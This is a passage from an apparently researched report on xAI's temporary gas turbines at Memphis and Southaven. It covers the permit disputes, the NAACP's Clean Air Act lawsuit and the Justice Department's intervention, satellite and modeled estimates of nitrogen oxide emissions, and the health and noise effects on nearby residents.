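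According to the Tri-State Defender, the department maintained that xAI had met every federal, state and local requirement, including those for modeling how the emissions would spread. Wittenberg (2025) notes in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* that company officials had met EPA administrator Lee Zeldin just over a month earlier. The timing does not show that the meeting influenced the county, which had held the same position on temporary turbines since the previous summer.

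### The appeal and what followed

On 16 July 2025 the law center appealed on behalf of the NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green, a Memphis-based environmental group. They asked the Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board to cancel the permit and declare that large turbines cannot be nonroad engines, according to the NAACP (2025). They argued that without such a ruling, xAI could bring in more temporary turbines at any time without telling anyone.

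xAI called the appeal "baseless" and "politically driven". It told WREG that it had already decommissioned all the temporary turbines and was running only those that the permit covered.

The board heard the case on 15 December, five months after the appeal. The city and county mayors appoint its members. The hearing at the University of Memphis lasted about seven hours, and hundreds of people attended in the morning. No member of the public had signed up to speak for xAI, so the chairman called on speakers whose names the company had supplied, according to the Memphis Flyer. They included xAI's health and safety manager.

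xAI's lawyer told the board that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud". The health department's lawyer said the EPA had told the county in several discussions that such turbines needed no permit. The board voted 6 to 1 to dismiss the appeal, with L. Yu Lin opposed.

Accounts differ on the reason for the dismissal. *xAI Colossus Memphis* attributes it to mootness, meaning that there was nothing left to decide once the temporary turbines were gone. The Tri-State Defender reports that their removal counted in xAI's favor and that most board members agreed the rules were unclear. The Memphis Flyer reports that the EPA's advice persuaded the board that the permit met the legal requirements. Mootness best fits the decision to dismiss and the law center's complaint that the board had not considered the merits. If mootness was the reason, a company could avoid a ruling on temporary turbines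 by removing them before the hearing.

Some board members were uneasy about the result. The Daily Memphian's *While board finds xAI’s air emissions permit valid, they were skeptical of* (2025) reported that the decision might come with a policy change.

A month later the EPA published the rule, in which it said it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources. This is hard to reconcile with the advice the county said it had received, though EPA staff may have said something different in conversation. According to the NAACP (2026), the law center sent the board the rule and asked it to make the health department change its policy.

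The construction permit expires on 2 January 2027. The local rules cited in the August 2024 letter also require a permit to operate, so xAI will probably need either an extension or an operating permit from the department to keep the 15 turbines running.

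## The Southaven plant and the federal lawsuit

On 25 July 2025, nine days after the NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green appealed xAI's permit in Memphis, the company emailed Mississippi's regulator, MDEQ, about a power plant just over the state line. Four days later, MDEQ agreed that the first turbines needed no permit. Within a year the plant had 69 turbines. The NAACP sued to stop them, and the case now depends partly on whether a private group can enforce the Clean Air Act when the federal government objects.

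### The exemption letter

xAI met MDEQ that summer to discuss a permanent gas plant of 1.2 gigawatts at Southaven. The company accepted that the permanent plant needed a permit but wanted power before the permit arrived. The NAACP (2026), in *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act*, pieced together what followed from emails that its side obtained through public records requests. In mid-July xAI's senior manager for infrastructure had said the company would be "copying and pasting" what it did at Colossus 1. The email of 25 July came from Brent Mayo, the executive who had left the Memphis permit hearing before residents spoke. Mayo told MDEQ that xAI would use "portable gas-fired combustion turbines" in the meantime and that, in the company's view, this was "allowed". The email gave no number of turbines, no model, no output and no emissions.

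Jaricus Whitlock, the head of MDEQ's air division, sent the two-paragraph reply, which cited a provision of the state's air code. The grounds for the exemption were the trailers and the 12-month stay, neither of which limited how many turbines xAI could bring. Whitlock also mentioned DeSoto County's existing air problems and "implore[d]" xAI to run the turbines in a way that minimized NOx and fine particles, but this request lacked the numerical limit and monitoring that come with a permit.

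MDEQ therefore granted the exemption without knowing how many turbines it covered, so it could not have worked out whether the plant would be a major source. It asked for details afterwards, in August, September and October.

### From three turbines to 69

xAI's consultant answered those requests with a number that kept rising. By mid-August 2025 three SMT-130s were on the site, and xAI planned to have 16 turbines in all. On 6 September the plan was 17, and on 10 September it was 18: seven SMT-130s, ten TM2500s (a larger trailer-mounted turbine) and one M35. Tom's Hardware reported seven Titan 350s at Southaven that month, but the consultant's list has none, so the seven were probably the SMT-130s, which come from the same manufacturer. In December the consultant announced nine more turbines, for a total of 27.

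The NAACP later told the court that all 18 turbines in the first group were in place by the end of August. This seems to conflict with the September emails, in which the last of them had yet to arrive. Aerial photographs confirm that 18 were on site on 31 October, and a thermal image from the same day shows at least nine running.

The number of turbines at Southaven grew faster after the NAACP sued. Aerial photographs from 14 April 2026, the day it filed its complaint, show 33 turbines. By mid-May there were 57, according to a WIRED count cited in Gizmodo's *Under Trump, DOJ Moves to Intervene in NAACP Lawsuit*.

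| Date | Temporary turbines | Capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2025 | 3 | about 50 MW | xAI's consultant |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | 354 or 400.5 MW | Aerial photographs and the consultant's emails |
| 3 March 2026 | 27 | 495 MW | Aerial photographs |
| 14 April 2026 | 33 | not given | Aerial photographs |
| Mid-May 2026 | 57 | not given | WIRED, cited by Gizmodo |
| Reported 14 July 2026 | 59 | not given | Regulators' emails |
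| July 2026 | 69 | 1,775 MW | MDEQ |

Both capacity figures for the first 18 turbines come from the consultant, who gave MDEQ higher ratings in September than in November. At the September ratings, the 27 turbines would total 566 megawatts, 14% more than the NAACP's figure of 495.

The counts of 59 and 69 turbines probably differ because they date from different times. Stanciuc took the lower number from regulators' emails, which must be older than the article, and xAI was still adding turbines. Some of the gap could also come from turbines delivered but not yet connected. Either count for early July understates the growth in capacity, because the later turbines were bigger. The first 27 averaged 18 megawatts each, and the 42 that followed averaged about 30. Between March and July, the number of turbines grew by a factor of 2.6 and their total capacity by a factor of 3.6.

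xAI had told the regulator much more than it told the public. Up to February 2026, the NAACP writes, neither the company nor MDEQ had announced that the temporary plant existed. In July Stanciuc put the number in the regulators' emails at about twice what xAI had admitted to. Residents could learn the size of the plant mainly from aircraft, satellites and records requests, as they had in Memphis.

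### The permanent plant and the 12-month limit

The permanent plant went through the ordinary permitting process. MDEQ published a draft permit for public comment on 16 January 2026, two days after MZX Tech revised its application, and issued the PSD permit 54 days later. The NAACP's lawyers describe the permit as containing "at least some" mandatory pollution controls. Their lawsuit does not challenge the permit and concerns only the temporary fleet.

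By July the temporary fleet had about 1.5 times the capacity of the permanent fleet meant to replace it. Replacing all of it would leave the site with less power unless the grid made up the difference.

On 30 July 2026, the state and MZX Tech agreed that 13 of the temporary turbines could stay until the end of the year. The first turbines were due to reach their 12-month limit two days later, so the agreement means the earliest arrivals can stay on the site for 17 months. xAI describes the agreement as an enforceable order with a retirement date for each turbine and cites it as proof that the turbines are "truly temporary".

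The order gives MDEQ a schedule it can enforce, which it lacked before. But it weakens the original exemption, because MDEQ's letter relied on xAI's intention to remove each turbine within 12 months. xAI can answer that it did intend this in July 2025 and that its plans changed. That may help show good faith, but it does not explain why a turbine that stays for 17 months should still need no permit.

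xAI told an appeals court that it had shut down and removed "nearly a dozen" turbines by 12 October. If it added none after July, just under 60 were left.

### Sixty days' notice, then a complaint

The Clean Air Act lets private parties sue a polluter, but they must first give 60 days' notice to the company, the state and the EPA. The company can use the time to comply, and the government can use it to bring its own case. If the EPA or the state sues and pursues the case diligently, the private suit cannot go ahead.

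The NAACP had already sent xAI such a notice in June 2025, about the turbines at Colossus 1. On 13 February 2026, it sent one about Southaven to Musk, the EPA's administrator, Mississippi's governor and MDEQ, among others. Neither the federal nor the state government sued. xAI added six turbines between early March and mid-April. The NAACP and its Mississippi conference filed *NAACP v. X.AI Corp.* on 14 April, the 60th day after the notice.

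The NAACP's suit makes three main claims. The first two are that xAI lacked the ordinary construction permit and the PSD permit for the temporary plant. The third falls under a separate program for hazardous air pollutants, which applies because the turbines can emit formaldehyde. The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 per day of violation, which would go to the US Treasury.

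An organization can sue over a power plant only if at least one member has suffered, or is about to suffer, an injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) describes several such members. One is a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. Another is a retired man with existing health problems who spends most of his days working outdoors, about five miles away. The NAACP relies on the pollution reaching these members and on how they have changed their lives to avoid it. They do not have to show that the turbines have already made them ill.

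On 6 May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continued. To get one, it has to show that it will probably win the case, that its members would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, that this harm outweighs the harm to xAI, and that the order would serve the public interest. The court set a hearing for 24 August, but it had not taken place by mid-October.

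### The federal government's case for ending the suit

On 15 June 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice asked to join the suit as a plaintiff and then to have the whole suit permanently dismissed (*The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, 2026). According to *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, this was the first time the United States had joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it.

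The plan depended on the department joining as a plaintiff, because federal rules of procedure let a plaintiff withdraw a case without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer or asks for summary judgment. xAI had done neither. The Clean Air Act gives the federal government a right to intervene in any citizen suit, and the department argued that anyone who intervenes by right gains all the powers of an original party, including the power to withdraw the case.

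The department also argued from the design of the Act. Congress made the EPA and the states the main enforcers, and the Supreme Court has held that citizen suits exist to "supplement rather than to supplant" them. In the department's view, deciding not to enforce a law is part of enforcement, since an agency has to weigh its resources and the government's other aims. That decision would mean little if any private group could sue over the violation anyway. The penalties would go to the Treasury, so on this view the NAACP was collecting money for the government against its wishes.

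The department's constitutional argument follows from this. Article II gives executive power to the president, who must see that the laws are faithfully carried out. A private group that seeks public penalties over the president's objection is arguably using that power. The department asked the judge to read the Act as giving the government a veto over citizen suits, rather than to strike them down. That reading would let her avoid deciding whether the suits were constitutional without a veto.

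The weakest point in the Justice Department's argument is that the Clean Air Act does not expressly let it dismiss citizen suits. Congress expressly wrote that power into the False Claims Act, under which private whistleblowers sue over fraud against the government. Beveridge & Diamond noted in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* that the department was asking the court to create a similar power by implication. The comparison is also imperfect because whistleblowers sue in the government's name, while the Clean Air Act lets people sue on their own behalf. The NAACP, for example, wants cleaner air for its members as well as penalties for the Treasury.

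The notice rule raises another difficulty. Congress let the government stop a citizen suit by bringing its own case and pursuing it diligently. That option would be nearly pointless if the government could withdraw the citizens' case and do nothing.

The department's two arguments don't depend on whether xAI complied with the Act. The department told the court that MDEQ had required no permits, but didn't ask it to rule that MDEQ was right. The EPA's January statement about portable turbines would have made the exemption awkward to defend.

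The EPA's role was unclear at first. The agency referred questions to the Justice Department the day after the filing and said it was not a party, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*. But the Act gives the right to intervene to the EPA's administrator, and the motion had come from "the United States". *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reported on 8 July that the department had added the administrator, Lee Zeldin, to correct an apparent mistake. The NAACP had meanwhile asked the judge to strike the government's request.

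A government win would matter well beyond air pollution because the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and other environmental laws have similar citizen-suit provisions. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that even a limited win might encourage the government to step into other cases.

### Grok and the military

The Justice Department's factual case rested on a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. Stanley described Grok as one of only four proprietary AI models that can support national security work, and one of three suitable for critical operations on the military's secret and top-secret networks. He credited the military's version, the Grok Gov Model, with enabling US forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours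 during Operation Epic Fury, part of the war with Iran. He wrote that many of the military's tools would suffer severely if limits on energy or spare computing capacity kept it from using and upgrading the model.

Earthjustice dismissed this reasoning in *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI*. Its enforcement director, Laura Thoms, said, "This isn't about national security," and called the motion an attempt to protect rich technology companies.

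The military appears to rely on Grok, and because the classified networks have only three suitable models, losing one would leave it more dependent on the other two. But the government did not establish how much of the Southaven plant that work needs. The passages it quotes from Stanley's declaration give no figure in megawatts or chips. Colossus 2 also serves commercial customers, and xAI leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, a month before the declaration. xAI could presumably have kept some of that capacity for the military.

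The department itself told the judge that its reasons should not affect her decision, because courts should not review why the government declines to enforce a law. It argued that the request to dismiss would therefore have been just as valid without the declaration. The military's needs are more relevant to the injunction, for which the judge has to weigh the harm to each side and the public interest.

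xAI made that case on 12 October in a brief to the Fifth Circuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), the company wrote that the military was relying on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict. If the district court granted the injunction, xAI argued, Grok "would effectively cease to function" and the company would lose billions of dollars. The brief also named Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini among the models that the Southaven facilities support. An injunction would therefore hurt companies that had no part in xAI's decision to run turbines without permits.

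Much of that dependence is recent. xAI took on Cursor as a customer in April 2026 and Anthropic in May, both after the NAACP had given notice that it would sue. Courts tend to give less weight to harm that a company has brought on itself. The grid connection that Musk announced on 29 November could also weaken the claim. If it supplies almost a gigawatt, losing the temporary turbines would no longer mean losing nearly all of the site's power.

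Mississippi also sided with xAI. Governor Tate Reeves urged the judge to protect "vital state and national interests" and cited about $20 billion of xAI investment in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. The state argued that shutting down the turbines would disrupt its economy and upset the balance between state and federal regulators. Its support carries some weight because the Act gives states the primary role in permitting, though Mississippi was also defending its own agency's decision.

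### xAI's own defense

xAI filed a separate motion to dismiss in June. It argued that the NAACP lacked standing, that Mississippi had already treated the turbines as mobile sources exempt from permits, and that the citizen-suit provision was unconstitutional because only the executive branch can enforce federal law.

The second argument is closest to the facts. A company that asks its regulator before building can fairly complain if a court later holds that the regulator was wrong, especially when the state still stands by its answer. But xAI's email left out the size of the plant, and the company kept adding turbines after the February 2026 notice set out in detail why the exemption might not hold. Its reliance on the letter looks more reasonable for the first 18 turbines than for the last 36, which arrived after the NAACP sued.

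xAI broadened its objections in its reply of 24 July, accusing the NAACP of interfering with decisions that Congress had left to government bodies and of "stepping into the shoes of the government itself", according to MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026).

### The October rulings

By early October Judge Debra Brown had said she intended to deny the government's request to intervene, but she had not issued a written order. The Justice Department appealed anyway, arguing that the delay amounted to a "constructive denial", and asked the Fifth Circuit to halt the case before the injunction hearing. The appeals court refused because Brown had not yet ruled.

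In her order of 19 October, Brown allowed the government to join the case but held that it could not end the case on its own. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) quotes her central finding that no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act gives the government that power. The phrase comes from the rule that when one reading of a law might be unconstitutional, a court can choose another, but only if the words can fairly bear it. Brown added that she did not share the government's "serious constitutional doubts" in any case.

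Four days later the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP. It asked Brown to declare that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). Brown had just refused to make nearly the same ruling.

The government's filing against the NAACP is a crossclaim, a claim between parties on the same side of an existing case. Headlines such as that of Moltzen (2026), *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, made it sound like a new lawsuit. The government was formally on the NAACP's side because it had joined as a plaintiff. An intervenor also has to file a document setting out its claim, and the court had directed the EPA to do so, according to a footnote in the filing. The government seeks only a declaration, not money from the NAACP. It most likely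 repeated the rejected argument in this form to preserve it for an appeal.

On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own motion on all three grounds. She rejected the mobile-source exemption and found that the NAACP had standing under the Act. Bot Mutiny quotes her conclusion on the third ground, that the citizen-suit provision "does not violate Article II of the Constitution". She also found no breach of the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand government power to private parties. Her Article II finding makes it hard to see how the government's crossclaim, which depends on the same article, could succeed before her.

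The Fifth Circuit may be more receptive. The Justice Department's motion cites Judge Edith Jones's 2024 dissent in a citizen suit against ExxonMobil, in which she wrote that the Act permits such suits only with the consent of the governing authorities. Beveridge & Diamond noted that several of the court's judges had raised similar concerns in that case. They were in the minority and the dissent isn't binding, but a panel that included some of them could disagree with Brown.

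### What the court has yet to decide

The October rulings settled, at least in Brown's court, who may sue and whether the mobile-source exemption applies, but not whether xAI broke the law. As of 22 November, Earthjustice's timeline of the case ended with the 30 October ruling and showed no decision on the injunction and no settlement. xAI could still run the turbines more than six months after the NAACP asked for an emergency order.

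Delay helps xAI on the injunction because the state's order requires the last temporary turbine to be gone by July 2027, after which there will be none left to shut down. In Memphis, the removal of the temporary turbines helped to end the appeal before anyone ruled on their legality. The Southaven case is less likely to end that way because the NAACP is also seeking penalties for days that have already passed, and that claim would probably survive the turbines' removal.

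xAI faces a second suit over the plant's noise, and it denies the claims in that one too. In October 2026 real estate agents acting for the company went door to door in Colonial Hills offering to buy houses, on condition that the owners stayed out of the noise suit. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Offers to Buy Southaven Homes Near Turbine Plant* (2026), relaying The Guardian, puts the target at 418 homes, based on a recording of one agent. Eighteen owners had reportedly agreed to sell, and county records showed five completed purchases since 9 October.

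At the area's average price of about $180,000, all 418 homes would cost about $75 million, which is less than Anthropic pays SpaceX for two days of computing. The purchases would have little effect on the Clean Air Act case, because the NAACP needs only one member with standing and some of its witnesses live five miles away. They could shrink the noise suit considerably. Gavin Foust, whose elderly neighbors had just agreed to sell, told The Guardian he would reject the offer because he would have to give up the right to sue.

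## What is known about the pollution

The NAACP's emission figures for Southaven are calculations of what the turbines could release in a year at full power. Two other kinds of number often appear beside them: pollution levels that a computer model predicts for the surrounding air, and measurements of the air itself. Good measurements came only in August and November 2026, when two research teams reported satellite evidence that nitrogen dioxide around the plant had risen by about half. The turbines' NOx emissions are less certain, because the two teams' estimates differ by a factor of four.

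### What the turbines could emit

The 33 turbines on site in April 2026 could emit 2,508 tons of NOx, 236 tons of fine particles and 25 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026). The later fleet could allegedly emit more than 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde, Tom's Hardware reported in November.

The NAACP told the court that the next largest industrial source of NOx in the 11-county Memphis area emitted 743 tons in its most recent reporting year. The 33 turbines' potential emissions are more than three times that amount, but the 743 tons are actual emissions, and the turbines do not all run all the time. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites records showing that 60 turbines ran for a combined 21,439 hours in June 2026, about half the hours possible. A later NAACP filing, reported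 by Scientific American, put the site's possible emissions at about 26 times those of TVA's Allen gas plant, a comparison that calls for the same caution.

MZX Tech modeled how weather would carry exhaust from the permanent plant, assuming it emits almost 425 tons of NOx a year, and found effects as far as 20 kilometers away. The NAACP reasons that the temporary turbines must affect the same neighborhoods because they could emit several times as much. That inference is fair, but nobody has published the same modeling for the temporary turbines.

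The permanent plant could also emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to the permit application that Floodlight cites. TVA's Shawnee coal plant, the second-largest emitter in the utility's region, released 5.8 million tons in 2023, the public radio station WPLN reported.

### What the tests in Memphis could detect

In June 2025 the City of Memphis hired a contractor to sample the air at City Hall, in Whitehaven and at a church in Boxtown. The samplers ran for 10 to 13 hours a day on 13 and 16 June. The Memphis Flyer reported that the city called the results "definitive and reassuring", although the city's press release also described them as "only a snapshot in time".

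The second description is more accurate. Krystal Pollitt, who studies air pollution at Yale, told MLK50 (2025) that the wind on those days would not have carried xAI's exhaust to the church. The contractor had also put the church's sampler under a staircase, where the building could block the airflow. The method could not detect nitrogen dioxide below about 20 parts per billion. The federal annual limit is 53, so the turbines could have added a substantial amount undetected. The only laboratory sample above its detection limit was a trace of formaldehyde at City Hall, miles from the turbines. The test is reasonable evidence that average levels at those three places were not dangerous on those two days, but it can't show how much the turbines contributed.

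*Air quality tests around xAI’s Memphis data center raise questions* (De Chant, 2025) reports that the Southern Environmental Law Center criticized the city for not testing for ozone. Testing for it would not have helped much, though. Ozone forms over hours as NOx drifts and reacts in sunlight, so a reading at the church would have reflected pollution from the whole region. The federal ozone standard is also based on a three-year average.

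Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, analyzed satellite data at TIME's request. Average nitrogen dioxide levels in South Memphis were 3% higher after June 2024 than before. Peak levels rose 79% immediately around the data center and 9% in Boxtown. The researchers emphasized the peaks because high concentrations do more harm, but peaks also depend more on a few days of unusual weather. The Allen power station is about 1.7 kilometers from Colossus 1, so their pollution is hard to separate. Qiang and colleagues found a small rise there in the fall of 2024 but, because of this difficulty, declined to attribute it to xAI.

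New monitors may provide better ground-level data. In July 2025 Memphis Community Against Pollution announced a $250,000 sensor network that would also record wind speed and direction, which makes it possible to trace pollution to a source. The county had a $411,000 federal grant for a monitoring station in South Memphis.

### Southaven from the ground and from space

The official network has no nitrogen dioxide monitor near the Southaven plant. The two nearest are 25 and 28 kilometers away, and federal records through May contain no 2026 data from the closer one.

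Taylor Logsdon, a Colonial Hills resident, set up three monitors of her own. A preliminary analysis found that over four months, fine particles around her house were above the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time. The monitors could not identify whether the particles came from turbine exhaust, smoke, traffic or another source. A result that high also needs to be checked against a reference instrument.

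Floodlight's thermal drone footage from January 2026 shows that 15 turbines were running, but a thermal camera can't measure NOx. MDEQ did not dispute that the turbines were running and replied that they were still exempt. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* describes another video, by Oil Field Witness, of plumes at Colossus 1. That video supports the claim that the site was emitting methane, but it doesn't show how much NOx the turbines released.

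The strongest evidence comes from TEMPO, a satellite instrument that scans North America every daylight hour. According to NASA, it detects gases by how they absorb and scatter sunlight. Each reading measures the total nitrogen dioxide in the column of air above an area of about 2 by 4.5 kilometers.

*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite measurements from April to July 2026 with those from the same months of 2025, before the turbines arrived. Within 10 kilometers of the plant, the average nitrogen oxide column (the amount of the gas above a given area of ground) rose by 50%. The highest readings were over urban Memphis, northeast of the plant, in 2025 and immediately north of the plant in 2026. Winds were about 15% weaker in 2026, which is too small a difference to explain the change.

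Qiang and colleagues did more to rule out other causes. They used the difference between the nitrogen dioxide level within 5 kilometers of the plant and the level 10 to 20 kilometers away, so that regional changes would largely cancel out. The remaining increase equaled about 49% of the earlier average over the plant, and a second satellite instrument also showed a jump. The increase was the most unusual at any of 656 US urban locations in any year since 2020. The extra nitrogen dioxide lay downwind of the turbines, fell by half within about 4 kilometers and grew as xAI added turbines without catalysts. The two TVA gas plants in the area could have caused the same increase only by emitting about 75 times what they reported.

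It is hard to see what else could produce that pattern. About 116,000 people live in the area where the increase was largest, two-thirds of them in Tennessee, and 76% are Black. The researchers chose the level of increase that defines that area. The satellite measures nitrogen dioxide through a column of air, not its concentration at street level, so how much more of it those people breathe is still unknown.

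### Why the emission estimates differ

Gauld and colleagues also estimated the emission rate from the satellite data. They rotated the scans so that the wind always pointed the same way, averaged them over two weeks and subtracted the pattern from before the turbines arrived. Then they added up the nitrogen dioxide across the plume and multiplied it by the wind speed, with an allowance for the nitric oxide that TEMPO doesn't detect. When they tried this on seven US power plants with monitors in their stacks, the results were too low by a factor of 1.78. They corrected the Southaven figure accordingly:

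489 kg per hour × 1.78 ≈ 870 kg per hour

This is the average after February 2026, plus or minus 165 kilograms an hour. The first detectable plume, in December 2025, came to 530 kilograms an hour, and emissions peaked at about 1,250 in August.

Qiang and colleagues instead calculated emissions from each turbine's operating hours, capacity, fuel use and typical emissions, assuming it ran at 80% load. Their estimate was 216 kilograms an hour for April to July. The table converts the main figures to the same units, using short tons.

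| NOx figure | Kind | Kg per hour | Tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 temporary turbines | Potential | 260 | 2,508 |
| Later temporary fleet | Alleged potential | over 518 | over 5,000 |
| 41 permanent turbines | Company's modeling | 44 | almost 425 |
| Temporary fleet, April–July 2026 (Qiang and colleagues) | Calculated from operating records | 216 | 2,090 |
| Temporary fleet, after February 2026 (Gauld and colleagues) | Satellite estimate | 870 | 8,400 |
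| Next largest industrial source | Reported emissions | 77 | 743 |

If the emission rate estimated from satellite data continued for a year, the total would exceed the alleged potential emissions of the later turbine fleet. Either the satellite estimate is too high, or the usual emission factors are too low for these turbines and they emit more per megawatt-hour than the NAACP's expert assumed.

There are reasons to doubt both estimates. The satellite correction is based on remote power plants, while Southaven is on the edge of a city with many other sources. Even without the correction, though, the satellite estimate of 489 kilograms is more than twice the lower estimate. Qiang and colleagues checked their emission factors against stack tests of two similar turbines in California and their fuel use against pipeline deliveries. Neither check shows how well the water injection at Southaven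 works, and the temporary turbines don't have the continuous NOx monitors that would show this.

The lower estimate is safer to use for now. It is still nearly three times the emissions of the next largest industrial source and more than eight times the 250-ton threshold for a major source.

### Health effects and their cost

Long-term exposure to nitrogen dioxide is associated with heart and lung disease. Ozone can trigger asthma attacks. Even brief exposure to smog raises the risk of respiratory problems, according to the World Health Organization, which ProPublica cites. Fine particles are associated with early death and with hospital admissions for heart failure and stroke. A federal court in Missouri found in 2019 that no level of them is safe. Turbines emit some of these particles directly, and others form when NOx reacts in the air. Formaldehyde causes cancer, but the published figures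 for Southaven are potential emissions rather than measured ones, and both satellite teams studied only nitrogen dioxide.

Many people near the Memphis site were already ill. When the turbines had been there for less than a year, Wittenberg (2025) reported in *‘How come I can’t breathe?’* that South Memphis led Tennessee in emergency visits for asthma. That ranking mostly reflects older causes, but it means added pollution reaches people who are more sensitive to it.

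Qiang and colleagues estimate that the Southaven fleet causes about 4.4 premature deaths a year, at a cost of $49 million. They used an air quality model to calculate how much NOx turns into fine particles and where the particles travel. They then assumed that the risk of death among people over 30 rises by 6% for every 10 micrograms of particles per cubic meter, and valued each death at $11.3 million. Other models and assumptions gave between 1.5 and 8.5 deaths. The estimate leaves out ozone, asthma from nitrogen dioxide and the particles that turbines emit directly. It also uses the lower emission rate. Deaths in this model rise in proportion to emissions, so the satellite rate of 870 kilograms an hour would imply about 18 deaths a year.

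Only about half of these deaths would be within 150 kilometers of the plant, because the particles take hours to form. Over 80% would be outside Mississippi, the state that exempted the turbines.

Pollution from grid power also causes deaths. Per megawatt-hour, the fleet's NOx does about 3.6 times as much harm as the NOx from grid power. But when Qiang and colleagues added sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the total harm from the two sources was about the same, because coal plants supply part of the grid. With catalysts on every turbine, on-site power would have done less total harm per megawatt-hour than grid power.

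The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) puts the health damage from the permanent plant at tens of millions of dollars a year. This is surprisingly high compared with $49 million for the temporary fleet, because the permanent turbines would emit about a fifth as much NOx. The study probably includes more pollutants or assumes a stronger effect on health.

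### Noise

Scientific American's reporter described the plant's noise as a constant drone, like a plane that takes off and never leaves, which a $7 million sound wall did little to muffle. Logsdon's children say it keeps them awake. Krystal Polk, whose family home faces the plant, canceled a Fourth of July gathering because of the noise and worry about the air. The nurse who wore earplugs at night has since moved away.

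In March 2026 the acoustics firm Roland, Woolworth & Associates reported that low-frequency noise from the plant could be 4 to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. That is roughly 20 to 40 decibels above the background, since people generally hear an increase of 10 decibels as a doubling of loudness. Low frequencies pass through walls more easily than high ones. The noise is much easier to trace to the turbines than an asthma attack is, which helps explain why residents brought a separate class action over lost sleep and falling property values.

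### Which turbines have controls

xAI, the city and the Greater Memphis Chamber have said that emission controls will keep pollution well below EPA requirements. MLK50 makes clear that this promise covers the 15 permanent turbines at Colossus 1. A chamber representative acknowledged in June 2025 that the temporary turbines then on the site lacked the technology. xAI did not respond to questions from Floodlight or Scientific American about Southaven.

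At Southaven, 14 temporary turbines have catalysts. Qiang and colleagues calculate that the others produced about 78% of the fleet's electricity from April to July 2026 and 98% of its NOx. Adding catalysts to them would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths. But the health benefits would be worth less than 8% of the cost over the few months those turbines have left at Southaven. On a new turbine that runs for 30 years, the benefits would be worth about one and a half times the cost.

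The state's schedule removes turbines mainly in the order they arrived, and most of those with catalysts arrived first. All 14 turbines with catalysts must stop by the end of 2026. The turbines still allowed to run in January 2027 will emit about 16% more NOx per megawatt-hour than the December 2026 fleet.

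## Why oversight ran behind construction

Mississippi's regulator took four days to exempt xAI's temporary turbines from permits and 201 days to permit the plant that is replacing them. Slow procedure can explain only part of why oversight ran behind construction, because the exemption that let the turbines start came quickly.

### The intervals compared

The table sets the main waiting times beside the time xAI says it needed to build its first cluster.

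| Interval | Dates | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI builds Colossus 1 | Early May to early September 2024 | 122 | Construction (131 days from the first visible site work) |
| First formal complaint to the Memphis permit | 26 August 2024 to 2 July 2025 | 310 | At least four months without an application, then review |
| xAI's email to MDEQ's exemption letter | 25 to 29 July 2025 | 4 | A decision by the agency |
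| Application to PSD permit at Southaven | 22 August 2025 to 11 March 2026 | 201 | Review, a revised application, public comment |
| First Southaven turbines to the lawsuit | 1 August 2025 to 14 April 2026 | 256 | 196 days before the notice, then 60 days' notice |
| First Southaven turbines to the mobile-source ruling | 1 August 2025 to 30 October 2026 | 455 | The same 256 days, then 199 in court |

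The dates are correct, with small exceptions. NAACP (2026) announced the Southaven permit on 10 March, but its lawyers later gave the court the date as 11 March. Using the earlier date would make that interval 200 days. Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) gives 1 August 2025 as the day xAI began installing and operating the turbines. In its complaint, the NAACP claims only that operation began by October. The ruling came 376 days after 19 October, when the first chips were running.

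The 310 days in Memphis overstate how long a permit takes. xAI applied in January 2025, and the county then took between five and six months. The permit covered only the permanent turbines, so the groups that had complained about the temporary ones never got the decision they asked for.

MZX Tech revised its Southaven application 145 days after filing it, and the state issued the permit 56 days later. The company probably spent some of those 145 days answering questions from the agency. The public part of the process, from draft permit to decision, took only 54 days. Scientific American reports that more than 300 people came to the hearing and that every speaker opposed the permit. It also cites local reports that nobody from the permit board attended.

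### Delay or choice

Procedure accounts for much of the 455 days. The court had to hear both sides and also consider the federal government's attempt to end the case. The NAACP asked for an emergency order on 6 May 2026 and got a hearing date 110 days away. The court then postponed the hearing, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026).

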